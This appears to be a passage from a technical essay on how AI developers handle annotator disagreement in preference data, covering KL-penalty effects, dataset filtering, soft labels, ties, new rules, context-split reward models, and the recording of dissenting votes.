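$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

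The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the assistant's probabilities $\pi$ and the starting model's probabilities $\pi_0$, multiplied by a penalty weight $\beta$. If only two responses are possible, the best solution is:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose a reward model learns from a soft label of [0.6, 0.4], so that it scores A 0.41 higher than B, and the starting model gives the two responses equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the ratio of A to B is $e^{0.41}$, or about 1.5, and the trained assistant gives A 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, so the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the assistant gives A 98% of the time.

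| Penalty weight | 52/48 split | 60/40 split | 75/25 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 98% | more than 99.9% |

At the lowest weight, the assistant is almost as consistent on a 60/40 question as it would be if everybody had agreed. The developer also keeps a reward model whose small score gap reflects the split. Very close questions remain unpredictable at these weights, and a lower weight gives the assistant more freedom to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

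The calculation does not settle whose view should win. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the 40% who prefer B get their preferred response 2% of the time, hardly more often than if the developer had discarded their labels at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", the loss to a minority compared with a model trained for that group alone. If getting one's preferred response is worth one point, the minority's regret is 0.98 and the majority's is 0.02. At a weight of 1, the figures are 0.60 and 0.40, so the loss is shared more evenly. But the assistant then gives different answers to the same question at random, which is the problem raised in the accountability argument. A developer who keeps divided labels throughout reward modelling can still override the minority at this later stage, perhaps without noticing, because the penalty weight looks like a technical setting.

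It also doesn't ensure consistency across similar prompts. Suppose a user rewords the question, and the reward model makes a small error and now predicts a 45/55 split. At a weight of 1, the assistant's use of A falls from 60% to 45%. At a weight of 0.1, it falls from 98% to 12%. With the lower weight, the assistant is highly consistent when the wording stays the same, but a slight change in wording nearly reverses its behaviour.

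Labels that follow a shared rule offer some protection here. If 95% of labels favour A, the score gap is about 2.9, and an error of the same size would leave A far ahead. Majority votes help much less. If many similar prompts each split the public 60/40, panels of five will choose A on only 68% of them, so a reward model that treats these prompts alike will learn a gap of about 0.77. The protection from a shared rule is the best remaining argument for convergent labels, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer could also test the reward model on reworded prompts and train it to score them alike. That requires consistency between prompts rather than between people.

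### What written principles settle

If annotators need a shared rule to produce matching labels, the value of those labels depends on whether people who read the rule agree about what it requires. Defining the terms does remove some disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same labels every time, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding, but a definition would remove it without overriding anyone's values. Detailed guidelines also greatly raised agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

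A general standard for an assistant leaves more room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They then had three language models judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with the full OpenAI spec of the time, which the judges were given. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

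Claude and o3 disagreed on 32% of responses. Claude was stricter, but that alone could explain only about 13 of those percentage points. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the assistant supplied one. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible, so the judges disagreed about what the principle of accuracy requires, just as annotators disagree about whether swatting has to be forceful.

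Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also found conflicts within the spec. If a request for risky information might have a legitimate use in research, refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering breaks a safety principle. The responses of all five OpenAI models failed the check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those that the models had handled very differently. The researchers take such failures as a sign of a faulty spec, since five different approaches had all failed. But at least one response passed on about 95% of even those difficult requests, so outright contradictions seem to be uncommon.

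A more frequent problem for anyone labelling preference pairs is that both responses may comply with the spec. Judges found all five responses compliant on 17.9% of the requests that the OpenAI models handled very differently. In one such case, a user asked for instructions for making weapons for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to build a firearm, but only some offered safer ways to protect oneself. An annotator comparing two of these responses would have to choose on grounds other than compliance, so annotators who followed the spec perfectly could still disagree.

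These requests were deliberately difficult, the judges were 2025 models, and OpenAI has since revised the spec. OpenAI's own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), uses simpler, everyday requests. A grader model scored responses to 596 prompts, each testing a particular clause, and compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. In theory the grader needed only the spec, but Guo and Wolfe also gave it a short explanation of what compliance meant for each prompt, because this made the grading more accurate. When an explanation led to a different verdict from a human label, a reviewer decided whether the explanation, the grader or the person was wrong. Guo and Wolfe do not report how often that happened.

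OpenAI seems to expect this. Its account of the spec compares the document to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations its drafters did not foresee. It also lists ambiguity that allows several reasonable readings as one of the usual reasons for updating the text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers and don't teach a reader what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, the difficult cases still depend on whoever interprets the principles. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), Buyl and co-authors similarly argued in 2025 that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over how to rank responses when principles conflict or leave gaps.

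Written principles therefore settle some disagreements and turn others into disputes about interpretation. This still improves accountability, because a critic can point to a sentence in the principles and propose a different one. The remaining disputes also give developers a reason to keep unaggregated labels, even when they aim for agreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues use disagreement between judges to find clauses that need a clearer definition or another example, which a merged verdict would have hidden.

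### One ruling with recorded dissents

The courts that Xu and colleagues take as a model publish dissents alongside a binding ruling, for accountability and because later courts may draw on them. Similarly, an AI system could act on one decision while its developers keep a record of the other positions and the reasons for them. Xu and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a language model mediated by turning the written views of small groups on divisive political issues into statements that helped the members find common ground. Such mediation might reduce the number of dissents, but a statement that many people can accept may not answer the question a developer needs answered.

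The analogy fits the accountability argument well. Everyone with the same request gets the same treatment, and people who disagree can see that the developer considered their position. It also shows that developers can choose one behaviour for the assistant without deleting the votes against it, though they often do both together. If a developer keeps those votes and opinion later shifts or a new group of users objects, it can return to the earlier labels without collecting everything again.

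The comparison with judges fits the labels less well. Judges hear arguments from both sides and explain their conclusions, and a dissent influences later cases through its reasoning. An annotator usually clicks on a response and moves on, perhaps without any settled view. A record that 40% preferred B shows that some annotators disagreed, but a later developer could not tell whether they found A dishonest, too long or merely dull. To record dissents that later developers could use, a project has to ask annotators for their reasons when they label, at least for the pairs they disagree on.

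## Handling preference pairs that stay divided after guideline revision

Four annotators comparing responses A and B may still disagree after the developer has revised the guidelines several times and checked for mistakes. The developer can then drop the pair, merge the votes, change the question annotators answer, or write a better response. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, each choice sets a different target for A's score minus B's.

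| Option | Three prefer A, one prefers B | Two prefer each |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | No target | No target |
| Mark a tie | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the majority label | As large as possible | None without a tie-break |
| Keep a soft label | ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 | 0 |
| Write a new rule and relabel | Large, in the direction the rule requires | The same |
| Split by context or user | A separate gap for each context | The same |
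| Train a new response | New response above both A and B | The same |

### Dropping the pair

Dropping a pair assumes that little can be learned from it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers filtered one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues later studied. Three annotators scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the scores differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three closest scores and removed the sample if even those differed by more than two points, which happened to about 10% of samples. In total, filtering excluded about half of all annotations. The researchers acknowledged that some of the differences could come from individual preferences rather than misunderstandings.

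Xu and colleagues note that the original release contained only average scores, and that the individual annotations came in a later update. The published agreement figure therefore described the filtered data. For helpfulness, it was a weighted kappa of 0.791, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues put the excluded samples back and report 0.389, but they were studying preferences between responses, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

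In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They again kept the three closest scores. If those three still differed by more than two points, they excluded the pair as too subjective or poorly judged. This rule can hide strong disagreement. If five annotators give −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3, the filter discards the last two scores, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the first response.

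Reward models trained on filtered data can still perform well. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% after training on the earlier HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. But the two datasets also contain different responses, and Wang, Dong and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data.

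Four votes are also a rough way to find contested pairs. If the public splits 60/40 on a pair, all four annotators will still agree 16% of the time, and one annotator's mistake is enough to divide the vote on an easy pair. A filter that removes every divided pair will therefore keep some contested pairs as if everyone agreed and discard some easy ones.

The assistant's behavior on the dropped prompts then depends on what the reward model learns from similar pairs. If a developer drops every pair on which people disagree about length, the model will learn about length from the remaining pairs, where the longer answer may have won because it was more accurate. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also cites earlier work in which discarding difficult pairs did harm, although it found that training on pairs whose responses had similar scores produced worse assistants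 than training on pairs with a clear winner. It recommends training on the easy pairs first. The result may not carry over to divided pairs, because similar scores are not the same as divided votes.

Dropping divided pairs is easier to defend in a benchmark that needs clear winners. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of reward models for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair came with a written criterion, and three annotators chose the response that met it better or declared a tie. The researchers discarded 23% of instances for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences, which left 3,725. A written criterion evidently does not remove all disagreement, and scores on this benchmark don't show how a model handles the pairs that still divide annotators.

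Zhang and colleagues' proposal to remove divisive prompts from WildBench has a different weakness, because it would delete some prompts without a known reason. Of the 50 prompts their model flagged, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear requests. At least 21 had neither problem. The researchers do not report how removing the flagged prompts would change the ranking of assistants.

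### Ties, majorities and soft labels

A tie is the right label if the responses are equally good or nobody has a settled preference. Training on a tie pushes the two scores together. Under the training formula in the previous section, equal scores leave the ratio of A to B unchanged from the starting model, so the assistant keeps whatever tendency it already had. A tie label also treats two opposed camps as if they were indifferent. Many developers do not train on ties. Wang, Zeng and colleagues released the pairs whose average score rounded to zero, but left them out of reward model training.

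Reward models also have trouble predicting ties. Jin and colleagues' model was 73.7% accurate when it only had to pick winners and 65.4% accurate when ties were possible. Some of that drop is inevitable, since a guess among three answers is right less often than a guess between two.

Keeping the majority label assumes that the dissenters are mistaken or that the developer may outvote them. It also gives the assistant a firm preference even where another four annotators might have voted the other way. Chua and colleagues' data show that picking winners can distort how responses compare overall. When they chose one winner for each of their 107 prompts, the first response won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14. But majorities had accepted the three responses on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. The second response also received more acceptances in total than the first, so the first response's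 lead may have come partly from how the researchers broke ties.

A developer can instead give more weight to reliable annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) tested this on MultiPref, where annotators recorded their confidence. Estimating each annotator's reliability and using it to infer the preferred response worked better on every measure than dropping the least confident samples. This method also changed the training objective, though the paper attributes most of the gain to the cleaner labels. However, such methods may treat someone who consistently holds a minority view as unreliable.

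A soft label keeps the split, on the assumption that the votes reflect stable preferences, but with four votes per pair it is a rough estimate. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried two kinds of soft label in Bradley–Terry training, one based on the annotators' average opinion and the other on how far they agreed, and concluded that soft labels can be difficult to use effectively. Fang and colleagues, whose method is meant for divided preferences, store each pair as a winner and a loser with a soft label. They discard evenly split pairs, which would most directly teach a reward model to score two responses equally.

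### Five treatments of the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how such choices change an assistant. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each response received about three toxicity ratings on a five-point scale, and the raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the responses.

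The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all without the usual safety restrictions. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preferred and rejected responses but no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
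|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. The second row complicates this conclusion, because averaging also merges the ratings into one label, yet it did about as well as keeping them all. The average and majority versions cover the same items, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them.

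A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and five possible answers. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have no most common value, and the researchers broke such ties at random. If three people chose ratings at random, all three would differ 48% of the time. The "majority" label was therefore often one person's rating, which would explain why it did barely better than a single rater. The experiment is good evidence against majority votes on a fine scale with few raters, but weak evidence that a developer must keep every label.

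The poor result for unanimous items is also hard to interpret. Only about 260 of the 1,761 responses can have had unanimous ratings, so the models trained on them had far less training data. A fair test would have used the same number of examples for every version.

The study is also limited as evidence about divided pairs because people rated single responses instead of comparing two, and the outcome was toxicity as scored by one automated judge. A model can score as less toxic without serving the people who disagreed any better. Still, how disagreement is handled clearly matters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and those trained on the majority rating.

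### Writing another rule

A developer who writes a new rule assumes that the question has an answer they are entitled to choose. Annotators then relabel the divided pairs using the rule. If the rule is clear, their new labels agree and the assistant learns to treat similar requests alike. Kraus and Kroll, in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), point out that related ways to force a decision, such as using a tie-breaking annotator or discussing each case, rest on the assumption that disagreement has obscured a single true label.

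Clarifying a rule can greatly increase agreement, as it probably did for HelpSteer2, which told annotators, for example, how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 before the final filtering. But HelpSteer2 also removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest scores, so the figures do not show how much the clarifications helped on their own.

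A developer with many divided pairs may want a model to relabel them. Liu and colleagues checked two ways of doing this against human judgement. When one older reward model decided which labels to reverse, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, so it could have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. When the researchers combined two reward models, people agreed with 92% of the reversals and 86% of the labels left unchanged.

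After several revisions, another rule may settle only the few pairs that prompted it. It can also hide disagreement among annotators, because those who follow the rule no longer record their own preferences.

### Splitting by context or user

If annotators disagree because they want different things, the developer can add what they want to the reward model's input. Jia, Song and colleagues did this in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), using 10,794 comparisons from a public chatbot ranking, all on creative or everyday subjects. Two annotators reread 50 of the pairs and considered both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them.

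The researchers had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each response, such as depth for one and brevity for the other. They then turned every pair into two training examples with opposite winners, each with its own criterion.

Seven ordinary reward models, which saw no criteria, predicted the users' choices on the test pairs with 59% to 70% accuracy. The customisable model with 4 billion parameters picked the response that matched the criterion about 95% of the time, even though the tests included criteria that the researchers had deliberately made incomplete or partly misleading. GPT-4.1 was correct about 84% of the time on the same tests.

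The 95% overstates how well the method would serve real users. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, so each criterion was a hint about which response to choose. A user who asks for "a good answer" gives no such hint. The best version also read the two responses side by side, while a version that scored each response separately, as reward models for training assistants usually do, reached only 71%. Jia and colleagues used their model to rank chatbots and left the training of an assistant to future work.

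Their rankings do show how much a single standard can hide. DeepSeek-R1 came first of 12 assistants when judged on detailed analysis and last when judged on concision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from last to first. The two rankings were almost reversed (rank correlation −0.83).

Splitting fails when the assistant can't tell which context applies, so the developer still needs a default. It is also unsuitable for cases that a user's wishes should not decide. If a reward model accepted any criterion from a user, someone who wants dangerous instructions could define a good response as one that provides them.

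### Asking, or giving several answers

Some pairs stay divided because each response answers a different reading of the prompt. The developer may prefer a third response that asks what the user meant or covers both readings. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so a sentence giving both dates is more useful than choosing one by vote.

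This option works only if users tolerate an extra question or a longer answer. It goes wrong if the assistant asks about things it could have inferred, or presents two sides of a question that has one correct answer. The developer also has to collect new labels, because the original votes don't show how people would rate the third response.

Automated judges can undermine the training. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge to score responses to unclear requests out of 10. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Users might also prefer responses that cover several readings, but a developer who wants an assistant to ask questions should not rely on such a judge for the labels.

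### An invented batch of 1,000 pairs

The options work best in combination. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 preference pairs with four labels each, 300 pairs are still divided after three rounds of guideline revision, 180 of them three to one and 120 two to two. The developer asks the same annotators to label those 300 again two weeks later and give a one-sentence reason for each label, which requires 1,200 extra labels. The reasons and repeated answers are enough to sort the pairs by the cause of disagreement.

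| Cause | Pairs | Option | Kept with existing votes | Relabelled | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length or format | 80 | Split by what the user wants | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Taste in creative writing | 30 | Soft label | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Some annotators missed a factual error | 40 | Check the facts, then use a hard label | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Safety | 40 | New rule | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Unclear prompt | 50 | New response that asks or covers both readings | 0 | 50 | 0 |
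| Annotators changed their own answers | 40 | Tie | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| No cause found | 20 | Drop | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | | 110 | 164 | 26 |

The developer can train on 974 of the 1,000 prompts. Dropping every divided pair would have left 700. Majority voting would have kept all 1,000 but decided 120 of them by coin toss.

One safety pair uses a real MultiPref prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Response A lists some, and response B says that physical discipline is not acceptable. Suppose the annotators split two to two. A soft label would leave the assistant without a clear policy, and varying the answer by user would give the harsher advice to the people most inclined to follow it. The animal bears the harm, so the owner's preference is a poor reason to vary the answer. The developer writes a rule against recommending pain as a training method, and all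 four annotators then choose B. The rule settles 34 of the 40 safety pairs. On the other six, annotators still disagree about what the rule covers, such as whether restraining a dog counts, so the developer leaves those pairs out of training and refers them to whoever maintains the policy.

The gold or silver necklace question is a good example of a disagreement about length. The developer has no reason to insist on either the 356-word response or the 53-word one, since only the user has to read it. Going by the annotators' reasons, the long response is better when the user wants detail, and the short one is better when the user wants a quick answer. If the user hasn't indicated which they want, the assistant follows a default that anyone can change. Another developer, whose assistant reads its answers aloud, could reasonably write a rule favouring brevity and relabel all 80 pairs.

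The least certain decision is treating the 40 pairs on which annotators changed their answers as ties. Some of those annotators may have been tired rather than indifferent, and two rounds are too few to tell. The soft labels for creative writing are also imprecise for any one pair, though a reward model can average out some of that error if it is trained on many similar pairs.

### What to record

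Other people can judge these choices only if the developer keeps the votes from before the merge. For the two examples, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Record | Pet pair | Necklace pair |
|---|---|---|
| First labels, guideline version 3 | A, A, B, B | A, B, A, B |
| Repeated labels, version 3 | A, A, B, B | A, B, A, B |
| New labels, version 4 | B, B, B, B | None |
| Label used in training | B | A for detail, B for brevity |
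| Reason for the choice | The animal bears the harm, so everyone gets one answer | Only the user is affected by the length |

Each column of votes should list the annotators in the same order, under anonymous identifiers, so that a reader can see which of them changed their answers. The guideline version matters because annotators answered different questions under versions 3 and 4. If the version were left out, the pet pair would appear to have eight votes for B and four for A, and two annotators would seem to have changed their minds when they had only followed a new instruction.

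Developers should also publish agreement at each stage. HelpSteer2 does this, so readers can see that part of the final agreement figure came from filtering. Xu and colleagues ask developers to report how they chose annotators as well. They cite an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

The record should include the 26 dropped pairs and the reason for dropping each one. The developer found no cause for the disagreement on 20 of them, but someone who knows a dialect or religion unfamiliar to the annotators may recognise what those pairs have in common.
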